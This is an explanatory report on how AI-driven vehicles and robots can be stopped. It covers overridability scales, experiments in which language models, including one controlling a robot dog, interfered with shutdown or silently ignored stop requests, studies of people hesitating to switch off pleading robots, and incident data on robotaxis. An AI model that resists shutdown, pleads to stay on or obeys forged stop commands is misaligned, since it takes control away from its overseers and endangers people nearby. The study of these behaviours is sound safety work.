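The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of its difficulty for an AI system in a physical setting. A person needs a few seconds to notice that a colleague has left his desk, but the six models failed to do so in all thirty attempts. Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but during the preparations for Butter-Bench, a model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs after approaching to photograph them as a warning to people. A 50% success rate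 can be useful in software if someone checks the results and discards the failures, but it would be unacceptable for a taxi.

The conversion also fails in the other direction. If Waymo's test cars disengaged at random, once every 19,234 miles on average, they would have an even chance of driving about 13,300 miles without a disengagement, which would take more than 500 hours at 25 miles an hour. This would not show that the system could complete any software project, let alone one that takes a person 500 hours.

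### Two taxis at Level 4

Suppose two driverless taxis stop and block the entrance to a hospital. One has a steering wheel and pedals, like Waymo's Jaguar, and the other has neither, like Zoox's taxi. Both are at Level 4, since each AI drives within set conditions and reaches a minimal risk condition by itself. If the two AIs were identical, they would also have the same place on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same grades under ALFUS and, from the passenger's point of view, the same level under the scheme for AI agents.

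A police officer can do different things with them.

| | Taxi with a steering wheel | Taxi without one |
|---|---|---|
| How the officer can move it | She drives it herself | The company directs the taxi's own AI |
| What she needs from the company | Permission to use manual mode | Its help with the whole manoeuvre |
| If the AI has failed | She can still drive it | She has to wait for a tow truck |

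J3016 has separate terms for a vehicle that only an AI is meant to drive and for a "dual-mode" vehicle, which an AI or a person can drive. This distinction is by type of vehicle and is not part of the automation level. An interviewee in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), referring to a privately owned Level 5 car, called the dual-mode vehicle "still a hypothetical vehicle".

A steering wheel is not enough if manual mode stays locked and the company does not answer. A vehicle's level of autonomy does not determine whether it has a good override. One of the best overrides in J3016 belongs to a Level 2 parking feature. The driver stands outside the car and holds down a button on the key while the car parks itself. If a dog walks into the way, the driver releases the button and the car stops. An engineer could fit a similar button to a Level 4 car.

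### What a scale of overridability would record

A useful scale would start with the person trying to intervene, because the ranking of the vehicles depends on who that is. The taxi with the steering wheel is better for an officer at the kerb, but the wheel doesn't help a passenger in the back seat on the motorway. For each person, the scale would record which commands work (braking, holding the car still, steering it or shutting down the AI) and whose permission each command needs. Perez would also record what evidence the person must have before acting, because a control that requires proof of danger is slower to use than one that anyone may use on suspicion.

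The scale would need to record two times, how long it takes to get permission and how long the machine takes to respond at a given speed. It would also need to record what state the machine ends up in and whether the command stays in effect or lapses, as the captain's trim inputs did on flight 302. Finally, it would list what must still be working for the command to take effect, because an override that depends on the AI, the mobile network and the 12-volt supply may be unavailable in the emergency it is needed for.

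These entries do not add up to a single number, because a fast brake that only the company can apply is neither better nor worse in general than a slow one that any passenger can apply. They can still be measured, and California's immobilisation reports already include how many minutes pass before someone drives a stranded car. A regulator could go further by reversing the test that Feng and colleagues propose, which adds human help until the AI succeeds. The regulator would ask an officer who has never seen the vehicle to stop it, hold it and move it, then to repeat the attempt with the network down and again with the AI switched off. It would record how long each step took and where the officer failed.

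## Experiments on whether AI models allow a robot to be shut down

Having an officer stop, hold and move a vehicle would test whether the controls work, but not whether the AI might interfere with them. Decision theory gives reasons to expect a machine with an unfinished task to avoid shutdown. Researchers have looked for this behaviour, known as shutdown resistance, in language models, and in one case the model was running a robot.

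### A robot dog and a red button

In February 2026 Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published a study of a robot dog controlled by a large language model. According to its *Technical Report*, the model received images from the dog's camera, sent movement commands and had to patrol a room. A big red button in the room was labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". After someone pressed it, the robot was due to shut down at the next action, so a model that had seen the press still had time to respond.

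The model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 trials in simulation. These counts leave a lot of uncertainty, especially for the physical robot. The true rate probably lies between about 11 and 60 per cent for the physical trials and between about 42 and 62 per cent for the simulated ones (95 per cent Wilson intervals).

The physical robot's lower rate could easily be due to chance. If its true rate were also 52 per cent, ten trials would produce three or fewer cases of interference about one time in seven. The difference could also be real, for instance if the press was harder to see through a real camera, because a model that doesn't see the press can't respond to it.

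When Palisade explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, the model interfered less often, but it still sometimes did so in simulation. In its summary, Palisade describes the controller only as "an LLM". The choice of model could matter a great deal, because models have behaved very differently in software tests.

### The larger study without a robot

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would shut down the computer. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

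According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when they were given no instruction about it. He does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption.

Instructions to allow the shutdown greatly reduced resistance. When one appeared in the user's message, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when it was also told to accept shutdown even with its task unfinished, and to 2 per cent when it was told that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

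Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This probably explains much of the gap between Grok 4's 72 per cent and the 97 per cent that Schlatter and colleagues report as the highest rate for any model under an explicit instruction. The finding is a concern for robots because a manufacturer would naturally put its safety rules in the system prompt.

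Thorstad argues that the problem is largely with Grok 4, and that the results for the other twelve models may even be evidence against widespread shutdown resistance. This is fair if only resistance that defies an instruction counts. But three models resisted in about nine out of ten trials when nobody had mentioned shutdown in advance, and a robot's builders may forget to mention it. His other objections are stronger. The trials used only one kind of task, and the model would have caused no harm by carrying on, whereas a patrolling robot could bump into somebody.

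### Ambiguous instructions or a drive to survive

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The interpretability team, which studies how models produce their outputs, rebuilt the maths test and gave it to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The user had asked the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. The team suspected that these instructions did not make clear which request took priority, so it varied them.

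| Situation | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice arrives during the task | 7% |
| Same, with advance instructions to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Same, with a clear statement that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown notice arrives after the task is finished | 100% |

Each row covers 1,000 runs. The 7 per cent looks worse than it is because the team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save or submit answers early. The instructions that produced full compliance in Gemini also produced it in 500 runs each with o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

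The model's written reasoning supports this explanation. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instructions, it wrote that it had to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of these cases it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the real puzzle. Whichever explanation is right, the test is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because a model that treats the situation as a puzzle may behave differently when someone really wants to switch it off.

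A small replication supports the DeepMind team's finding. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, a participant tested o4-mini with Palisade's code. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs under Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 under DeepMind's. The second result alone does not rule out a low rate of resistance, because a model that resisted 2 per cent of the time would have about a one in eight chance of never resisting in 100 runs. But the DeepMind team's 500 runs make a rate that high very unlikely for o4-mini.

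Palisade's results suggest that ambiguity does not fully explain the resistance. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of trials when told to put shutdown above everything else. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, but it tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the test and found them less effective than its own instructions. Unlike Palisade's, DeepMind's instructions also explained how to comply, which was to request the next problem as usual. Gemini had sometimes done nothing because it took silence to be the way to accept a shutdown.

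Palisade also found that models resisted substantially more often after a warning that they would never run again. In DeepMind's experiment, a similar warning had no effect once the priority was clear. Such a warning may matter only when the instructions leave the priority unclear, which would reconcile the two findings. This is a guess, because the experiments used different wording and mostly different models.

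Palisade and the DeepMind team disagree less than they appear to. According to Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn. AI sabotages shutdown to complete tasks*, Palisade attributes the behaviour to the models' drive to complete their task rather than a wish to survive. The DeepMind team does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, saying only that the maths test is too sensitive to wording to measure one. It also does not claim that its instructions would work elsewhere.

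A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the team had drawn the wrong conclusion. The commenter said a model could work out that staying on helps it finish its task, as decision theorists expect, and still obey a clear instruction because, for now, it gives the instruction more weight. Another participant replied that avoiding shutdown to finish the current task differs from a general tendency, acquired in training, to keep running. The first commenter saw no real difference, since a model that reasons this way about one task can do so about others. DeepMind's experiments cannot settle the disagreement, because under both views the model would comply when shutdown clearly takes priority.

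Robots already do things to keep running that people don't mistake for a survival instinct. In an essay relayed by Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter Marshall gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low, because its designers built it to do so. He considers it an open question why some models kept resisting shutdown after researchers had given priority to shutdown.

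For someone standing next to a robot, whether it stops matters more than the model's motive. The DeepMind team calls the danger it found an accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended. A person in a hurry will shout "stop" without explaining which instructions take priority, so the manufacturer has to settle that in advance.

### What newer models do when told to stop

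*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in October 2026. Thornley, who proved the three theorems about shutdown, is a co-author. The test inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent at work and records the model's next response. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or first check a digital signature that proves the request came from the authorised operator.

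The recordings came from two collections of programming and computer tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Each of the seven models faced six kinds of request, each inserted at ten points in 50 recordings from each collection, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

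The researchers also ran tests without the signature check. In a third experiment, they hid a false shutdown request in a file or database result that the agent was reading. The correct response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped by a false request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
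| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models had no way to check who sent a shutdown request, they tended either to ignore genuine requests or to obey false ones. Qwen ignored every false request but also almost half of the genuine ones, whereas Gemini obeyed most requests of both kinds. A robot that reads text through its camera could face the same problem if somebody held up a sign telling it to shut down. A digital signature would help with commands sent over a network, but a person who sees a robot arm about to hit a colleague has no time to provide one.

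In 61 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat, the model carried on even after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. This figure somewhat overstates the models' resistance to stopping, because in nearly a fifth of all SWE-chat failures the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. In other failures it put the task first or wrote that it had nearly finished. Some models treated a warning that they had almost used up their computing budget as a reason to hurry, although the same message included an instruction to stop at once.

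In the tests without a signature check, 77 per cent of the failures were silent, meaning that the model continued the task without announcing a refusal. Such a failure would be hard to recognise at first in a moving robot.

These results do not show that newer models resist less than the ones Palisade tested, and Grok 4.6's low rates cannot be compared with Grok 4's 72 per cent. Biyani and colleagues blocked every command the models issued, so no model could interfere with a shutdown mechanism. They recorded only how the models responded to a request, so a model that could talk its operator out of making the request would have counted as fully compliant.

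The SWE-chat tests have one advantage over the maths problems, which is that a model is less likely to behave well merely because it has recognised a test. Two other AI models judged how likely each transcript was to be a test, and they gave the SWE-chat transcripts an average of 79 per cent, close to the 81 per cent they gave to real use.

### What the robot's body contributed

In Palisade's robot study, the model learned of the shutdown by seeing a person press a button, whereas in the maths test it read a notice. This shows that shutdown resistance can occur when a model has to interpret a physical scene. But the model did not need the robot's body to interfere, because the shutdown passed through software that the model could access, as it did in the maths test.

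To interfere with a shutdown, a model needs both a tendency to interfere and a means of doing so. Palisade's set-up provided the means, and the trials measured how often the model used it. Many robots would not give a model that means. The models in the butter-delivery test could choose only from a fixed list of commands. If a model can send a robot nothing else, and the stop program ignores those commands, the model cannot change how the button works, even if it has a tendency to interfere.

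ScienceAlert's report on the software study quotes a comparison with heavy machinery, which needs "a big red button" within easy reach. Palisade's button looked like one but did not work like an industrial emergency stop. A switch that physically disconnects the battery from the motors and has no link to the AI would cut the motors' power every time, even if a model tried to interfere through software in every trial. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether such a switch would work. It does give a good reason to install one, and to be wary of any robot whose only stop control is an icon on a screen or a message to the computer that runs the AI.

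An independent switch works only if a person can reach it, and a robot could prevent that by moving away or standing in the way. Palisade's report does not describe the robot dog doing either.

### An experiment that would separate the switch from the software

Researchers could next test the same model, robot and patrol task with each of two buttons that look alike. One would send a message to software that the model can change, as in Palisade's study, and the other would disconnect the battery through a separate circuit. Researchers would need to describe the button accurately to the model in each trial, because it could not otherwise distinguish the two.

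Both buttons should take effect after the same delay, perhaps five seconds. If the second one cut the power immediately, the model would have no time to respond, and the researchers might mistake its inaction for obedience. A small controller that the model can't access could use the delay to make the dog lie down, much like the controlled stop in category 1.

The researchers would record separately whether the model tried to interfere and whether the dog stopped. With the independent button, the dog should stop every time, and any failure would mean that the circuit was not independent. The number of attempts to interfere is harder to predict. It might fall once the model is told that software cannot affect the button, or the model might use the dog's movements instead, for example by keeping the dog between the person and the button.

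A patrolling robot dog will sometimes get in a person's way by accident. To allow for this, some trials should use a third button that only rings a bell. If the dog blocked people heading for the shutdown buttons more often than people heading for the bell button, that would be evidence of physical resistance to shutdown.

The researchers could isolate the effect of having a body by repeating the trials with the model patrolling the room through fixed cameras. It would have the same task and see the same button, but could not move. Half of all the trials should include a clear instruction that shutdown takes priority, since the wording made so much difference in the maths tests.

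The experiment would need many more physical trials than Palisade's ten. Palisade observed interference in 30 per cent of trials on the physical robot and 52 per cent in simulation. If the true rates under two conditions were the same as these, researchers would need nearly 80 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

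## Experiments on whether people switch robots off or take back control

A switch that cuts a robot's power without involving its AI is useful only if somebody presses it. Psychologists have tested whether people will do so by asking them to switch off a robot they have just interacted with, sometimes one programmed to plead to stay on. Traffic researchers have measured how long drivers in simulators take to resume control of a car that was driving itself.

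### Robots that plead to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play Mastermind, a code-guessing game, for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. Each person played as the robot's partner, while an experimenter controlled it from another room. The robot gave either clever or poor suggestions. It was also either agreeable, asking politely if it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

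According to the instructions, switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality for ever. When the experimenter gave the order to switch it off by walkie-talkie, the robot began pleading. Its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial, an effect modelled on the disconnection of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Of the 49 participants, 11 dropped out of the analysis because of a software error or irregularities in the procedure. The other 38 all switched the robot off, after these average delays:

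| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

The longest average comes from only eight people, whose times varied so much that the true average could be anywhere from about 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues interpret the delays as a sign that people saw the clever, agreeable robot as more alive. But the timing included the robot's pleading, so some participants may just have been waiting for it to finish speaking.

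An experiment in which the robot pleads with everyone cannot measure the effect of the plea. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) compared a robot that pleaded to stay on with one that did not object. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao was either chatty, telling jokes and giving opinions, or businesslike. A voice on a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 of them, the robot said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and told them it was scared.

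Thirteen of those 43 people left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Among those who switched it off, the plea increased the average delay from 4.7 to 10 seconds. This increase was largest after a businesslike conversation, perhaps because the sudden emotion was unexpected. The robot's manner had no statistically significant effect on whether people left it on, only on how long they waited, although The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reported that people were more likely to comply with the plea of an impersonal robot. People who already disliked robots took about as long to switch off a pleading robot as a silent one.

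Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left the robot on why they did so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. A 21-year-old man wrote, "He asked me to leave him on, because otherwise he would be scared." Three said they had a free choice, two wondered if the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's objection.

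Many participants also had trouble with the button, which they had to hold down. The experimenter had mentioned this in passing before the tasks began. Only 36 of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off succeeded at the first attempt. Eight needed four to seven attempts, and eleven needed help from the experimenter. A taxi passenger who has never used the car's stop control is in a similar position, and in an emergency a failed attempt could delay the stop more than sympathy for the machine would.

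### Permission and orders

Horstmann's participants were divided on whether they had been asked to switch the robot off or given a free choice. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), their average answer was 2.9.

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, removed this ambiguity. They told 106 students in advance to switch off a Nao robot after finishing a task with it. As each student was about to do so, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. Seventy-one switched it off. The other 35 told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they did not want to or did not know what to do. After the experimenter assured them that switching the robot off would not harm it, they did so.

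These 35 people make up 33 per cent of the sample, close to the 30 per cent who left the pleading robot on in Horstmann's study. Őrsi's study is only a partial replication, because it had no silent robot for comparison. The two figures also count different things, since Horstmann's 13 people never tried to switch the robot off, while Őrsi's 35 switched it off after some reassurance. In both experiments where people had clear orders, every participant in the analysis eventually switched the robot off, so a plea may delay people who have orders more than it stops them. The students took 19.6 seconds on average to decide, which would be too long in an emergency such as a robot arm pressing on somebody's chest.

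Őrsi and colleagues also had some students supervise the robot, some work with it as equals, and others only talk to it. The share who hesitated to obey was similar in all three groups. Supervisors were faster to reject the plea but took longer to give in to it. Students who felt more tension after the plea were more likely to leave the robot on, which is a concern because emergencies are tense.

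People often obey orders to do worse things to a robot than switch it off. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, three participants refused to hit the robot, but most of the others stood up to do it within 25 seconds.

### How a shutdown looks to the person who causes it

In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) used an industrial robot arm with no face or voice. Forty students sorted screws while the arm moved as if following what they were doing. A researcher then asked each student to press the power switch to prevent overheating. For half of them, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm folded slowly inwards before the power went off.

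Of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse, 17 described it in negative terms, such as "dying", while 17 of the 20 who saw it fold up used neutral terms, such as "going to sleep". The collapse resembles a category 0 stop and the folding resembles category 1, a controlled stop, so a controlled stop may be easier on the person who presses the button as well as on the machine.

Oberlender and Erel's study does not show whether a gentle shutdown would make people press the button sooner, because each student switched the arm off once and the researchers did not report delays or refusals. A gentle shutdown could make people more reluctant next time. Students who saw the arm fold up rated it as more intelligent, and Bartneck's participants hesitated longer before switching off a robot that gave clever suggestions.

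None of these experiments compared a physical robot with one on a screen. *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* points out that researchers often use simulated robots because real ones are expensive and hard to program, so it matters whether people respond to both in the same way. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues at Yale found that people were more likely to follow an odd instruction, to throw a book in a bin, when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on video. If the same is true of pleas, having a body would make an AI harder to switch off even if it couldn't move.

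The delays in these studies are a poor guide to how long a taxi passenger would hesitate. Nobody was in danger while the participants decided, and switching the robot off did not leave them stranded on a motorway. Passengers might act faster because they fear for their safety, or slower because they are unsure what the car would do next. The experiments do show that a machine's speech can affect whether people use its off switch, so manufacturers can make sure that a car never asks its passengers to let it carry on.

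### How long drivers take to resume control

Taking over from a self-driving car is harder than pressing a switch because the person then has to drive. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers sat in a car that drove itself along a motorway, and either watched the road or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to resume control. There was no hazard ahead and no need to hurry. Drivers who were watching the road took about 2 to 26 seconds to take over, with a median of 4.6. Those who were reading took about 3 to 21 seconds, with a median of 6.1.

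The table shows how far a car travels in these times at 30 metres per second. The last column adds the 75 metres the car in the earlier braking example needs to stop once its brakes take effect.

| Takeover | Time | Distance before the driver has control | Distance to a standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2 seconds | 60 metres | 135 metres |
| Median, watching the road | 4.6 seconds | 138 metres | 213 metres |
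| Median, reading | 6.1 seconds | 183 metres | 258 metres |
| Slowest | 26 seconds | 780 metres | 855 metres |

A Level 3 system keeps driving while the driver prepares to take over, so these distances are not necessarily dangerous. They become dangerous if the system fails without warning or does not detect an obstacle, because even the fastest driver in the study would have travelled 60 metres before responding.

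Bo Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take back control from the automation. They were faster in urgent situations, and when the warning used sound or vibration rather than only a light or a message. They were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing something else that kept their eyes off the road. Drivers who had already been through one takeover in the same experiment were also faster. This suggests that simulator studies with repeated trials underestimate the delay on a real road, where a driver may not have had to take over for months.

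Eriksson and Stanton also argued that designers shouldn't use an average to decide how long drivers get to take back control, because half of drivers may need longer. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. The slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have missed a ten-second deadline.

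### Hands on the wheel and knowledge of the road

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment a driver touches the wheel or pedals, which can be well before the driver understands the traffic. In 2017, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter tested how long this understanding takes. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimate their relative speeds. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

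A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds may therefore know that a car is in the next lane but not how fast it is approaching. Braking in a straight line requires less of this knowledge than changing lanes, but the driver still needs to know whether another car is close behind. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again. Pilots can have the same problem, as on flight 302, where the crew had their hands on the controls but could not work out in time how to recover.

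These findings apply to test drivers, to owners of Level 2 and Level 3 cars, and to some extent to the remote drivers and police officers who may have to move a stranded taxi. They don't apply directly to a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi, who has no wheel to take. A remote driver who takes over a moving car faces the same task with a narrower view and a network delay, so is unlikely to be faster than somebody in the driver's seat. Simulators cannot show how people behave when a mistake could kill them. Participants also know they are in an experiment and probably expect something to happen.

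### The escalator at Davis station

In the experiments, participants were told that they could or should switch the robot off, and the simulated car prompted its driver. Nobody prompted the transit riders who passed a man trapped in an escalator accident at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. The accident happened shortly before 5 a.m., and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. According to Perez, who draws on news reports and surveillance video, they were using the adjacent staircase. Two stopped to tug at him, then left. Nobody called for help until he had been trapped for about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

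The two riders who pulled at him must have seen that something was wrong, yet neither pressed the marked button. They may not have noticed it, or may have thought that only staff could use it, but video cannot show why they didn't press it. Even when a control is easy to reach and anyone is allowed to use it, people may not use it if nobody has told them to.

The Davis station case alone does not show how often bystanders fail to act. It became known because it ended in a death, and newspapers seldom report cases in which a rider presses the stop button within seconds and the victim walks away. Perez cites a study of security footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. That figure may not apply to accidents with machines, since a fight is easier to recognise than a man caught in an escalator, who could look drunk or asleep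 from a distance.

A driverless taxi makes the bystander's task harder. Someone on the pavement who sees a taxi rolling towards a person on the ground has no stop button to press and may assume the car has already detected the danger. Passengers may assume the same, or think the company is watching. A stop button would solve only part of this problem. The car would also have to tell passengers at the start of the ride where the button is, when to press it and what the car will do once it is pressed. A passenger who has never pressed it may still need more than one attempt.

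## What happened with driverless vehicles and robots in public use

Most public evidence on stopping AI systems comes from incidents that caused harm. A passenger who struggles with a driverless taxi's stop control, for example, will rarely appear in any record if nobody is hurt. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI, to count how often anyone or anything had stopped the system.

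### What stopped the systems in Perez's count

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his method. Of the remaining 1,400, he dropped 187 in which the AI was only incidental to the harm. The table shows what stopped the system in the other 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
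| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Built-in stops, the nearest thing in the table to an off switch, ended fewer than 3 per cent of the incidents. Most of the other stops came from institutions, and many came after people had already been harmed. Official orders, for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes.

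Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and minor bruises, and resumed its patrol once its path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, and Perez coded the incident as having no stop. But when Uber suspended its test programme in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, he counted that as a stop by the company. The two cases look similar, so the totals depend on some fine judgements.

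Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Both values are modest, although kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. Perez resolved the disagreements under a fixed procedure and decided the ones about autonomous systems or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

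In 972 incidents, nobody stopped the system. Somebody could have used an existing means of stopping it in 340 of them. In the other 632, a means of stopping it was possible but absent, and Perez recorded whether technology or legal authority was missing.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Technology missing | Legal authority missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 126 | 506 |
| Physical harm | 51 | 13 |
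| Autonomous systems | 30 | 5 |

Here, "autonomous system" means a system that pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision. The term covers driverless cars and patrolling robots but not automatic emergency braking. The 30 technical gaps among autonomous systems involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system.

"Technology missing" can include machines that had a brake. Perez's examples are the mall robot and a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a white trailer in 2016, killing its driver. Both machines lacked the ability to detect the hazard in time, but the Tesla had a brake pedal and a driver who was supposed to use it. These figures are therefore weaker evidence of missing stop buttons than they seem.

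Chatbots and similar systems accounted for 18 of the 51 technical gaps in the physical-harm figure, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Without them, technical gaps still outnumber legal ones, by 33 to at most 13. But Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance and has no figure for how often the two models agreed on whether a gap was technical or legal.

The database also contains only reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later. If a passenger stops a driverless taxi just before it hits someone, the event may never reach the news. The share of incidents without a stop, 80 per cent, therefore does not measure how often people fail to stop AI systems in general. Autonomous systems were stopped more often than the rest, in 32 per cent of their 120 incidents compared with 18 per cent for systems with no autonomy. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions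 are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

### The taxi that drove away from the police

Only two of the 1,213 incidents are labelled as a system resisting a stop. In one, the chatbot Grok kept bringing a political topic into unrelated answers in 2025 after its operators first tried to correct it. The other involved a taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company.

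Crowe (2022), in *Watch a Cruise robotaxi get pulled over by SF police*, describes a video of a Cruise robotaxi stopped at a traffic light in San Francisco with its headlights off. A police officer walked up and tried the driver's door, which was locked. As he went back to his car, the taxi drove off. It pulled over less than ten seconds later with its hazard lights flashing.

Cruise first said that the car had yielded to the police and then pulled over at the nearest safe place, as intended. It later gave Crowe a fuller account. The taxi had stopped in its lane, and once the officer was clear of it, Cruise's staff directed it to pull over on the far side of the junction. Human error had left the headlights off. An officer contacted the company and issued no citation. Fortune (2022) also quoted Cruise as saying that San Francisco's police had a dedicated phone number for such situations.

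If Cruise's account is right, the taxi was following its operator's instructions when it appeared to flee. The officer wanted to inspect it where it stood, but Cruise's staff wanted it out of the traffic lane, and he had no way of knowing that they had told it to move. The account comes from a company with a reputation to protect, and the video cannot show who started the manoeuvre. Still, the taxi soon stopped with its hazard lights on, which fits Cruise's account better than an attempt to escape.

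Perez codes the taxi as a resisting system but also records that a technical stop was available and worked, so his sample has no clear example of a vehicle whose AI tried to avoid being stopped. The robotaxis that caused trouble over the next four years more often stopped where they should have kept moving, or missed an instruction to stop.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Many of Waymo's taxis then stood still, and the company explained why in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

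Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. If a car is uncertain, it may send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. This arrangement caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, the answers slowed, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or bring them back to the depot.

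Suppose remote staff for driverless cars can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Cars with the same software are likely to ask for the same kind of help at the same time, when staff are least able to provide it.

Waymo (2024) compared its remote help to phoning a friend, but a car that waits for someone's confirmation before moving depends on that person more than the comparison suggests. During the power cut, cars that got no reply stayed stopped, even though nobody had ordered them to stop.

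Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, about two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is for stops. Waymo said some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA counted at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car, and Waymo said these include cars parked out of the way of traffic.

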